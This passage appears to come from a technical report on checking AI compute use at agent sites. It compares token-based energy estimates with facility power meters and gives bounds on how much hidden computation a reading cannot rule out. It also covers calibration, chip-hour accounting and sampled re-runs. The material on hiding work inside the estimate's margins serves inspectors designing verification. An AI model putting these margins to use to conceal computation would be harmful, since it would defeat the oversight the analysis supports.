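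At level 4, where the timing and hardware are known, a simulator is the better choice. If the server also recorded the actual batches, the estimator can skip simulating the scheduling and add up the energy of the recorded steps.

Training jobs that agents launch need a separate method. Once an inspector has found a job in the scheduler's records, they can calculate its FLOP utilization from its settings and speed. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, found that power rises linearly with FLOP utilization when arithmetic limits the job's speed, as it does in most large-scale training. They ran almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU, one chip at a time. One line per GPU type predicted power with an average error of about 10%. Using a separate line for each number format and batch size cut the error to about 1%, no larger than the difference between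 repeated runs. The method wouldn't work for decode, where a chip can draw hundreds of watts at a utilization of 1% or 2%.

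## How wide the prediction band is for research agents

Each error described so far arises in one step of the estimate, but an inspector compares one prediction with one meter reading and needs to know how far apart the two can be when nothing is wrong. The prediction band is that range. If the log is complete and the method is sound, a 90% band should contain the meter reading on nine days out of ten.

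Published error figures often describe something narrower than the prediction band. A confidence interval, for instance, shows how precisely repeated measurements determine an average. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues give a standard error of 1.2% for the KV-cache coefficient of their SIMPLE law, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4% either side. But the law's predictions for a model left out of the fit missed the measured energy by 13% on average, because models differ in ways that four coefficients don't capture. Measuring the same 13 models more times would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't reduce that error.

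The 13% is an average error, so many predictions miss by more. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% band would extend about 27% either side of the prediction. That band would apply only to conditions like those of the test, which used dense models on one type of chip under heavy load.

A prediction band assumes an honest log and ordinary operation, whereas a worst-case bound assumes an operator who is trying to cheat. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates such a bound, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out if the operator chooses every setting to conceal it.

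### How errors combine

The estimate mostly comes from multiplying the number of calls, the tokens per call, the energy per token, and the overhead of the server and building, so its errors multiply too. An uncertainty of a factor of 2 either way means that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. If one step is uncertain by a factor of 2 and another by a factor of 1.5, and both errors reach their limits in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3.

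Independent errors rarely do that. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

combined factor = exp √((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) = 2.2

The largest factor mostly determines the width of the band. Adding a third step with a factor of 1.1 would leave the combined factor at 2.2, so improving the small factors first would barely narrow the band.

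Errors that differ from call to call may also partly cancel over a whole day. If each prediction is off by 10% in a random direction, the total for 10,000 independent calls of similar size is off by only about 10% / √10,000 = 0.1%. Calls in the same session aren't fully independent, because they share a transcript and often a server. In *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (2026), coding agents took a median of 31.5 turns per attempt at a task in one configuration. If the 10,000 calls came from about 320 sessions of that length, and all the calls in a session had the same error, the total would be off by about 0.6%. The error would be somewhat larger in practice, because 10 of the 48 attempts ran to the limit of 250 turns and would make up a large share of the total.

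Errors that all calls share don't average out as the number of calls grows. If an estimator assumes a cache hit rate of 98% and the real one is 90%, it underestimates the prefill of every call. Assuming the wrong batch size, architecture or building overhead also skews the estimate for every call.

In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled the electricity needed for AI use at Australian universities, treating the AI model's architecture as one unknown that applies to every call in a simulated year. A university with 20,000 students makes about 19 million calls a year, so differences between calls average out almost completely, but the 90% range still runs from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours, a factor of 15. An inspector with a log would get a narrower range, because the log gives the number of calls, which the researchers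 had to assume.

The choice of average can also introduce a shared error. In the same study, the median energy per request is 0.30 watt-hours and the mean is 0.80, so multiplying the number of requests by the median would give less than 40% of the total, however many requests there were.

### A day's traffic at four levels of log detail

In an illustrative example, agents at one site make a million model calls in a day, about as many as 930 agents would make if each made one call every 80 seconds. The average call matches the running example, and the model has the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, though the inspector may not know either fact. The meter covers the machines serving the agents and the building's cooling and power distribution, but no other machines.

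At 0.25 PFLOP per call, plus 20% for work that the usage counts omit, the day's computation is about 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Busy servers would use 1,530 joules per call, measured at the facility's meter. Adding the same 20%, then doubling the result because real servers are seldom that busy, gives about 1,000 kilowatt-hours for the day.

The table lists facts an estimator may not know and how much each missing fact can shift the result. Each factor can raise or lower the estimate, so a tenfold range is listed as a factor of 3.2 (the square root of 10).

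| Unknown | Factor for FLOPs | Factor for energy | Basis for the range | Log level that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per call | 3 | 3 | Agent logs: averages may differ several-fold from one product's medians | 2 |
| Model | 3.2 | 3.2 | FLOPs per token: outside evidence leaves at least a tenfold range | 3 |
| Cached tokens | 2.8 | 1.3 | Prefix caching: hit rates of 80% to 98% | 3 |
| Server load | – | 2 | Batching: one to seven requests at once, and up to two-thirds idle time | 4 |
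| Type of chip | – | 1.25 | Energy measurements: a median saving of 35% from the H100 to the B200 | 4 |
| Formula | 1.1 | 1.4 | FLOPs per token: about 10%. Energy formulas: 390 or 750 joules for the same call | None |
| Cooling and power distribution | – | 1.2 | Energy measurements: a PUE of 1.09 to 1.58 | None |
| Work missing from usage counts | 1.2 | 1.2 | Agent logs: up to 40% more for a safety monitor | None |

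These ranges are judgments based on a few published values. They should contain the true value about nine times in ten, but nobody has measured how often they do.

The cache hit rate affects FLOPs much more than energy. When it falls from 98% to 80%, the computation for the example call rises eightfold, but its GPU energy rises only from about 640 to 1,030 joules.

Server load covers both batch size and idle time because a quiet service has small batches and idle machines at the same hours. Treating the two as independent would make the band too narrow. A request that has an H100 to itself uses about twice as much energy as one that shares it with six others, and a server that is idle two-thirds of the time uses about twice as much energy per token as one that is always busy. Together, the two effects give a fourfold range, or a factor of 2 in either direction. Load doesn't affect the FLOP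 count, since a token takes the same arithmetic at any batch size.

Combining the factors gives the following bands. The worst case puts every error at its limit in the same direction.

| Log level | FLOPs, worst case | FLOPs, independent errors | Energy, worst case | Energy, independent errors | Expected meter reading (kWh), independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: calls only | 36 | 6.8 | 63 | 6.2 | 160–6,200 |
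| 2: plus tokens | 12 | 4.8 | 21 | 4.3 | 230–4,300 |
| 3: plus cached tokens and exact model | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 430–2,300 |
| 4: plus load, chip and timing | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 650–1,500 |

A real estimate would also change as new information arrived, but the table keeps it at 1,000 kilowatt-hours so that the widths can be compared.

Logging the model's identity and dimensions narrows the band more than logging any other single item. Adding only these to a level 2 log reduces the energy factor from 4.3 to 2.4 and the FLOP factor from 4.8 to 2.9. Adding only the cached token count would reduce the FLOP factor to 3.3 but barely change the energy factor. Once the log includes the model and the cached tokens, further additions would barely improve the FLOP estimate, and server load becomes the most useful addition for energy, reducing the energy factor from 2.3 to 1.6.

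Level 3 earns its narrow band only if the inspector knows the model's dimensions. Without them, most of the factor of 3.2 remains.

Level 4 depends heavily on the accuracy of the energy formula. Garland and Heneghan compared their model's predicted token speeds with published benchmarks on Nvidia's H200 and found 12 of 13 within a factor of two. The typical error in the natural logarithm of speed was 0.463, which gives a 90% band of about a factor of 2.1 either way if the log errors follow a bell curve. At fixed power, an error in speed produces an equally large error in energy. Using 2.1 instead of 1.4 for the formula's error would raise the energy factor at level 4 from 1.5 to 2.2.

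### A real agent log

*ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes agents that drafted a preliminary design for an ammonia plant, using Claude Opus 5.5 in the main engineering stage. The log of 63 sessions has 3.16 million output tokens, 14.7 million input tokens newly written to the cache and 565 million read from it, a hit rate of 97.5%. Because details of the model are not public, Schweidtmann's estimate from these counts ranges from 6 to 116 kilowatt-hours at the data center.

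For output, he uses Oviedo and colleagues' energy per token for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which gives 3.3 kilowatt-hours. For newly processed input, he uses 0.449 joules per token, calculated for a model with 120 billion parameters, and a PUE of 1.56, which adds 2.9 kilowatt-hours. He assigns no energy to cached tokens in the lower total, but counts each one as a newly processed input token in the higher total, which adds 110 kilowatt-hours.

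Neither extreme is likely, since decode still reads the cached tokens. For the running example, the SIMPLE law gives 8.4 millijoules of KV-cache reading per context token and 17.8 millijoules per new input token, or about 60 per new token after correcting for the long context. A cached token would then use between a seventh and a half of the energy of a new one. If the same proportions held for Schweidtmann's sessions, the total would be roughly 20 to 60 kilowatt-hours, which narrows the range from nineteenfold to threefold.

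That calculation narrows only the uncertainty about cached tokens. Schweidtmann notes that a larger model would raise both ends of his range. His estimate leaves out the simulator and other tools that ran locally, and the session that coordinated the other sessions. He had no meter reading to compare it with.

### Experiments that agents launch

Suppose the site's agents also launched training runs and evaluations that day, which used 10,000 H100 GPU-hours, an average of a little under half a GPU per running agent.

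If the scheduler logged those GPU-hours, the estimator needs only the power per GPU. If servers draw 40% to 90% of their maximum power, as Oviedo and colleagues assume, and PUE has the same range as before, each GPU-hour uses about 1 kilowatt-hour, give or take a factor of 1.6. The jobs therefore used about 10,000 kilowatt-hours, with a band from 6,400 to 15,600.

The calls add another 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Because the two amounts are added, their errors combine in kilowatt-hours. The band for the whole site runs from about 7,400 to 17,000 kilowatt-hours with a level 4 log of the calls, and from about 7,300 to 19,000 with a level 1 log. When jobs use most of the energy and are logged, the level of detail in the call records hardly matters. Logging the jobs' settings would help more, since Enskat and Wiesner predicted GPU power from FLOP utilization with an average error of about 10%.

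If nobody logged the jobs, the estimator has to guess how much computing the agents used beyond their own calls. Anthropic's demonstration with nine agents was consistent with anything from almost none to nearly nine GPUs per agent, which for 930 agents means up to about 200,000 GPU-hours a day. The number of chips at the site sets a tighter limit. If it has 1,000 H100s for experiments, they can supply at most 24,000 GPU-hours a day, and total energy use could then be anywhere from about 1,000 to 25,000 kilowatt-hours a day, even before allowing for the errors in each part. A fuller record of the agents' tokens wouldn't narrow this range.

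FLOPs are different because GPU-hours measure how long a chip was reserved, not how much arithmetic it did. If the chips ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 GPU-hours would come to 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 50 times the computation used by the agents' calls. A week of such jobs would reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model.

Garland and Heneghan assume 40% utilization for inference, based on measurements of 34% to 48% for attention during prefill and 43% for a large model's entire prefill. Large training runs are also limited by arithmetic, so a similar figure is plausible for them. An evaluation or reinforcement learning run that mostly generates text could have a utilization of 1% or 2%. If the type of job is unknown, the FLOPs estimate could be off by a factor of about 7 in either direction, compared with 1.6 for energy.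 Logging the type of job as well as its GPU-hours would remove most of that difference.

### Calibration and repeated comparison

A calibration run replaces several shared guesses with one measurement. The inspector has the site run a known set of model calls, with the same model, chips and batch sizes as the real traffic, and reads the meter while they run. Dividing the measured energy by the predicted energy gives a single correction for the formula, the chip and the building. If calibration cuts the formula's factor in the example from 1.4 to 1.1 and the overhead's from 1.2 to 1.05, the energy factor at level 4 falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from work missing from the usage counts, which a run of known calls can't reveal.

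A more detailed calibration fits separate energy values for different kinds of tokens. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, describes the procedure for individual turns:

1. Count the tokens that the model decoded, read from the cache and prefilled.
2. Record GPU power from the start of the call to the end, subtract idle power and add up the energy.
3. Fit a linear regression of energy on the three token counts.

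Schweidtmann lacked the coefficient for cached tokens. It holds only for similar output lengths, because each cached entry uses energy again with every output token. The method subtracts idle power, which has to be added back before comparing the estimate with a facility meter.

Calibration removes a bias shared across cases better than it removes errors specific to one case. Garland and Heneghan used a single memory efficiency value, 0.43, chosen so that their model matched six H200 benchmarks. On the other 13, measured speed averaged 1.04 times the prediction, so almost no bias remained, but individual predictions were still typically off by a factor of 1.6. A calibration run therefore has to use the site's own model and load, and a correction from a similar site may be little better than none.

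Repeatedly comparing predictions with the meter on ordinary days can narrow the band further. If the ratio of metered to predicted energy varies by 5% from day to day around a constant value, then after 16 days the inspector knows that value to about 1.25%, and the 90% band for the seventeenth day is about 9% either way. The inspector doesn't need to know what determines the ratio, so even a level 2 log, with a secret model and unknown batch sizes, could in principle give a band this narrow as long as nothing changed. The method assumes that the log was complete during those 16 days, because steady unlogged work would become part of the ratio.

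The calculation also assumes that daily errors follow a bell curve. Conformal inference, a method for building prediction ranges, avoids that assumption. With 99 past days, the inspector ranks the errors by size and uses the 90th smallest as the half-width of the next day's band. The new day then falls inside the band at least 90% of the time. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) explains that this guarantee needs only exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the days, including the new one, is equally likely.

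*OmniPilot* (2026) predicts how language models will perform on different GPUs, using 460 measurements of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on A100, H100 and H200 chips. Its prediction ranges contained the outcome for 80% of unfamiliar workloads when their width was set using whole workloads kept out of the fit. Coverage was only 64% to 69% when the width was set using random measurements instead, probably because the remaining data included close relatives of each measurement. An inspector could make the same mistake by testing a band on days that closely resemble the calibration days.

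The prediction ranges failed outside the measured conditions, and a wide range wasn't a reliable warning of this. *OmniPilot* therefore stores the limits of its data for seven characteristics and marks a prediction as low-confidence when any characteristic falls outside its limits. Even within those limits, its average power error was about 15%.

Conditions at an agent site can change within weeks. A new model or software update can alter the energy of every call, and traffic can change without any decision by the operator. If the hit rate in the example fell from 98% to 90%, GPU energy per call would rise by nearly 30%, far outside a band of 9%, and a level 2 log wouldn't show the cause. The inspector would have to recalibrate after each change, which requires the operator to report changes or the log to record the model and serving software versions. Until new comparisons accumulate, the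 band returns to roughly its uncalibrated width.

### No published test on real agent traffic

No published study appears to compare a token-based prediction with an independent meter on real agent traffic, so we don't know how often bands like those in the table would contain the meter reading.

Fortuna and colleagues ran the closest test on A100s, with 2 to 30 agents and 270 configurations for each of two models. Their predictions missed the measured GPU energy per query by about 10% on average. The comparison covers only GPUs in a controlled setup, and they derived the energy values for input and output tokens from the same kind of measurements.

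A second comparison in the paper shows how easily the measurement boundary can distort a result. To check their formula against another group's data, Fortuna and colleagues had to reduce the published energy of two small models by about 38%, because each model had run on one GPU in a four-GPU server and the published figure included the idle power of the other three.

Studies of working agents mostly rely on sensors inside the machine. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) adds up the energy used by the processors and the graphics card over an agent's whole task, including its tools, and separates out the energy used by model calls. The study of shared GPUs used the same kinds of sensors and notes that they cover only part of the electricity drawn from the wall. Luo and colleagues measured the whole server, but also with built-in sensors.

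*The Physical Cost of Context* (2026), a study of coding agents, states that measuring whole-system energy requires an external power meter, and its main procedure omits that measurement. Its main set of runs took 14.11 device-hours, and the GPU used 0.183 kilowatt-hours more than it would have used idle. That is an average of 13 watts above idle, so an external meter would probably have recorded mostly the GPU's idle power and the power used by the rest of the machine.

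Kocher and colleagues have already put an external meter on an H100 server to study training, so the equipment for a proper test exists. Running agents on such a server for a few weeks, with a complete log and each day's prediction fixed before anyone read the meter, would give the first measurement of how often the metered energy falls within this kind of band.

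## What a mismatch between log and meter shows

Suppose the site from the last example has a level 4 log, which predicts 650 to 1,500 kilowatt-hours for the day, and the meter reads 2,000. The argument that someone ran unlogged work goes like this:

1. The log is complete.
2. The estimate is sound, so the energy behind a complete log falls within the band.
3. The meter covers the machines that did the logged work and no others.
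4. The reading lies above the band.
5. Therefore unlogged computation took place.

In this argument by contradiction, the inspector assumes the first premise, that the log is complete, finds that the meter reading doesn't fit, and rejects that premise. But the reading conflicts only with the first three premises taken together. To conclude that the log is incomplete, the inspector needs separate evidence that the estimate and the meter are right.

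Chance can also produce a high reading. When a site hides nothing, its reading still falls outside a 90% band one day in ten, and about half of those readings are high. If each day's error were independent, such a site would have at least one high reading in about four months out of five. Waiting for several high readings helps with errors that change from day to day, but not with errors that every call shares, such as a wrong batch size, which could produce thirty high readings in a row.

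How likely a high reading is to mean hidden work also depends heavily on how common hidden work is. Suppose that one site in a hundred hides work, and that a site gets a high reading on 80% of days if it hides work and on 5% of days if it doesn't. Over 10,000 site-days, the sites hiding work would produce 80 high readings and the honest sites 495, so only 14% of high readings would come from sites hiding work. Nobody knows the real share of sites that hide work.

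### Innocent explanations

An operator facing questions would probably dispute the estimate first. It might argue that the servers were less busy than the inspector assumed, or that a software update made each call use more energy. The inspector can answer that a level 4 log records the load and a calibration run measures most of the rest, so the operator should be able to say what has changed since that run. This answer requires a detailed log. With a level 3 log, the band would extend to 2,300 kilowatt-hours, and the inspector would have no reason to question a reading of 2,000. An agreement should therefore specify what the log must contain, because otherwise operators who log less would face fewer questions.

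The meter may cover the wrong machines or the wrong hours. Equipment recorded in another log may share the supply line. If the log uses universal time and the meter uses a local time eight hours different, a third of the calls in the comparison come from the wrong day. Meters on individual server rows and a wiring plan can settle most of these doubts. Baker and colleagues also suggest inspecting the site for unmetered supplies and checking the readings against its cooling equipment and heat output.

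If the estimate and the meter reading are both accurate, the log is incomplete, which is a weaker finding than a violation. The meter reading is 500 kilowatt-hours above the top of the estimated range. At about 1 kilowatt-hour per GPU-hour, a single training job on 24 H100s would use more than that in a day, and the job might appear in the scheduler's records but not in the agent log.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that cheating, a random hardware error and a misjudgement by the checking software can all produce mismatches that look the same. If the parties excuse every anomaly as a malfunction, cheating carries little risk, but if they treat every bug as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance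 to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing on a series of investigative steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

He does not specify the steps. For an energy mismatch, an inspector could reasonably start with the least intrusive checks, first comparing the clocks and the wiring, then reading the scheduler's records, then repeating the calibration run. The inspector would ask to examine individual calls only if the gap remained.

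### From joules back to FLOPs

If the surplus does turn out to be computation, the inspector still has to find out how much. Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter gives only the total energy. The energy per operation and the overhead are both unknown, so many operation counts fit the same reading. The group measured the energy per operation on an A100 multiplying large matrices and found that it ranged from 0.786 picojoules for the most efficient 8-bit operations to 19.5 for the least efficient 32-bit ones. One kilowatt-hour could therefore represent anywhere from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a factor of 25. If an inspector knew that the chip was using 16-bit numbers, the range would narrow to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a factor of two.

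An agent's calls keep the arithmetic units busy only during prefill, which multiplies large matrices. When seven requests like the running example share an H100, prefill uses about 170 joules for 0.24 PFLOP, or 0.7 picojoules per FLOP. Decode uses about 590 joules for 12.5 TFLOP, or 47 picojoules per FLOP, because most of the energy goes to reading memory. A kilowatt-hour of unexplained chip energy could therefore correspond to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of prefill or 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of decode.

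Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOPs, which count each required operation once, from hardware FLOPs, which also count the operations that training software repeats to recalculate intermediate results. The meter reading depends on hardware FLOPs, while a calculation from the model's dimensions gives model FLOPs. The two counts are normally equal in inference but not in training.

Patterns in the signal over time can help distinguish training from inference. Kimpson (2026) found this for a single chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found it for simulated data center readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

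### A reading inside the band

A reading inside the band doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the logged work used 650 kilowatt-hours, the low end of the band, a reading of 1,000 would mean that something else used 350. A reading of 1,500, the top of the band, would mean that something else used 850, more than the logged work did.

The same reasoning applies to a large site with a much better estimate. If a site's log implies a draw of 10 megawatts, give or take 10%, the site could draw 1 megawatt more than estimated and stay within the margin. Repeated comparison might achieve about that accuracy under steady conditions. The Blackwell server from the agent tests drew 1,375 watts with two busy GPUs, or 1,650 watts after adding 20% for the building, so 1 megawatt would run about 600 such servers, or 1,200 GPUs.

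That number could easily be too low. If the logged work actually drew 9 megawatts, a reading just inside the band would leave room for another 2 megawatts, enough for 2,400 GPUs. Servers that are already on also need less additional power to start working. The Blackwell server would draw roughly 700 watts when idle, so putting it to work adds only about 810 watts at the facility's meter. At that rate, 1 megawatt would cover about 2,500 GPUs.

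Whether this matters depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, and 1,200 GPUs is a little below that scale. The band is far too wide for the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. If an eight-H100 server averages 70% of its maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, 1 megawatt at the meter supports about 930 H100s, which would reach 10²³ FLOP in about three days at 40% of their peak speed. The band is a percentage, so it widens as the site's power use grows. At 100 megawatts, the same 10% would cover 12,000 Blackwell GPUs.

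### An upper bound on hidden computation

Operators control many of the conditions that determine a chip's energy use, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* allows for that in its worst-case bound on hidden computation. Kimpson and colleagues express the bound as a share of the computation the chip could have done in the same time in the declared number format. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran, which the inspector would have to check separately.

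The calculation starts from the physical ranges of an A100:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Effect of the number format on energy per operation | 13.5-fold |
| Effect of the values in the tables | 1.88-fold |
| Effect of where the chip keeps the data | 1.04-fold |
| Effect of clock speed and voltage | about 1.5-fold (assumed, not measured) |
| Energy per declared 16-bit operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
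| Lowest energy per hidden 8-bit operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| Power without any declared work | 59.8 to 101.0 watts |

The researchers found the 0.51 picojoule figure by adding more and more operations to a fixed ten-second window and measuring how much the total energy rose as they did.

Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The upper bound on hidden computation is the smaller of two limits:

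energy limit = *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + Δ*P* / (*r*_hidden × *F*)

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × γ

Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, Δ*P* is the width of the overhead range, and *F* is the chip's peak speed in the declared format. The energy limit arises because the inspector has to allow for the highest energy an honest run could have used. If the declared work and the overhead actually used the least energy, the difference could have powered hidden operations. The capacity limit arises because those operations must also fit into the time the declared work left free. An A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so γ is 2 when the declared work is in 16 bits and the hidden work in 8.

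More declared work raises the energy limit and lowers the capacity limit, so the worst case is where the two are equal, at *h* = 0.42. At that point, the declared operations add 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 0.90 to the energy limit, and the overhead adds 41.2 watts / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion operations per second) = 0.26. The total is 1.16, which equals the capacity limit of 0.58 × 2.

The power reading can't rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of an A100 chip's capacity in 16-bit arithmetic. This bound assumes that every quantity takes its worst value at once, which nobody has shown a single workload can do. The bound falls to 91% when the speeds reached in tests replace the published peak speeds. The researchers also ran pairs of workloads with equal total energy, and in one pair the hidden work came to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case therefore lies between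 41% and 116%.

More information lowers the upper bound. Each row of this table keeps the conditions above it:

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy of the declared work, from re-running it under known conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two tested language-model layers | 0.071 |
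| The chip's overhead is that of a working chip, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The bound falls to 0.34 only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for checking that is ready for use. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The fall to 0.071 depends on a judgement about what hidden work would look like. The 0.51 picojoule figure came from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful, while layers taken from a trained model used at least 2.53 picojoules. The group doesn't claim that all useful computation needs that much energy. It separately argues that training a frontier model in 8-bit numbers isn't viable. If the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, the first two bounds would fall to 0.66 and 0.23.

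Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone constrain hidden computation only weakly and are better read alongside other signals. Their numbers come from one type of GPU and its built-in energy counter. The researchers don't extend the bound to a facility, where a building's meter would add uncertainty about cooling and the operator could divide the work among many chips. The numbers also don't apply directly to decode, because the tests with large tables involved little memory traffic.

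### Counting chip-hours instead

Baker and colleagues describe a way to avoid converting joules to FLOPs. The inspector uses meters on the servers' power supplies to count the hours in which the chips were active. The inspector then compares that number with the hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOPs / (peak FLOPs per chip-hour × utilization)

The operator has to explain any chip-hours that the declared work doesn't account for, and the number of those hours depends on the utilization the inspector assumes. Suppose a site runs 1,000 H100s all day, which makes 24,000 chip-hours, and declares 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 10% utilization, the declared work accounts for every hour. If the inspector assumes 15%, it accounts for only 16,000 hours, and an honest operator who reached 10% has to explain the other 8,000. If the inspector assumes 10% but the operator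 reached 20%, the declared work took only 12,000 hours, and the operator could have used the other 12,000 for anything without leaving a gap in the account.

Baker and colleagues would try to prevent the second error by assuming utilization close to the best that operators achieve in practice. That makes false alarms more likely, so they suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed figure, perhaps with compensation. They warn that the error may still be large, and that some operators have good reason to run less efficiently, for instance to answer users faster. They also consider capping how many hardware FLOPs an operator may claim per model FLOP, or matching the power pattern of each chip-hour to a declared workload, but neither method is ready to use.

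The operator knows the utilization and energy figures best but has an interest in the result. The chip's maker knows its peak speed, but Baker and colleagues note that a maker might cooperate with an operator from the same country, and they suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips instead. Public benchmarks are more neutral but seldom match a site's model and load.

An inspector can get better figures by witnessing a calibration run on the site's own chips and confirming that nothing else is running. Kimpson found that a reference recording that left out permitted work caused constant alarms, while extra work included in the recording could go unnoticed. A run reflects only that day's conditions, so the inspector should repeat it at unannounced times.

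The inspector could also take measurements on its own chips. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model, and the ranges agreed to within 2% to 3%. For other hardware they could only assume a gap. Assuming 0.2 picojoules per operation instead of 0.05 would raise the bound after re-running from 0.34 to about 0.54.

### Re-running logged calls

Checking the declared work itself means re-running some of it. In MIRI's earlier report, Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would be easy. The operator would have to hand over confidential code, data and model weights, so the re-run would have to happen in a data center that all parties trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also expect classifying work from power alone to be difficult, although temporary access to the operator's code might make it feasible.

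Cankaya's design tries to do without a shared trusted machine. Devices on the network cables record a hash of all the traffic entering and leaving the servers, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator sends the original data behind them into an isolated room inside the facility. There the operator, the inspector and a third party each re-run the computation on their own hardware, and a result leaves the room only if all three agree. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to criticize.

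Besides the text of the call, an exact re-run requires the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the software divided the model among chips, and the batch size at every step, because the order of additions affects rounding. Of these, only the batch size changes while the service is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. That number would also remove much of the uncertainty about server load from the energy estimate.

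The number of re-runs doesn't grow with the number of calls. If a share *p* of the records is false and every check finds a false record when there is one, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the records are false, and 3,000 clean checks lower that limit to 0.1%. These limits apply to the share of records. To get a limit on the share of energy, the inspector would have to pick calls in proportion to their predicted joules, which means checking long calls more often.

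Sampling from the agent log can show that its entries are true, but it can't reveal calls that the log omits. Cankaya's recorders would help because they capture traffic even when the log omits the call. Traffic that the operator couldn't match to any declared work would then need an explanation.

Cankaya wants such evidence on every workload because he considers totals, such as a model's training FLOPs or the split between training and inference, too coarse for many rules. This objection is hard to answer for rules about what agents may do, because permitted and forbidden research sessions can use the same number of tokens and joules, and even a perfect match between log and meter wouldn't distinguish them. Totals are more useful for enforcing a limit on computing, because the inspector only needs to know whether enough chip-hours remain for a large violation.

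In his design, resource accounting supports the evidence about individual workloads. The inspector would simulate how much of the chips' memory and arithmetic units the declared work used, then compare the result with the tokens or training steps the servers produced. A power meter could add a check that doesn't depend on the operator's software.
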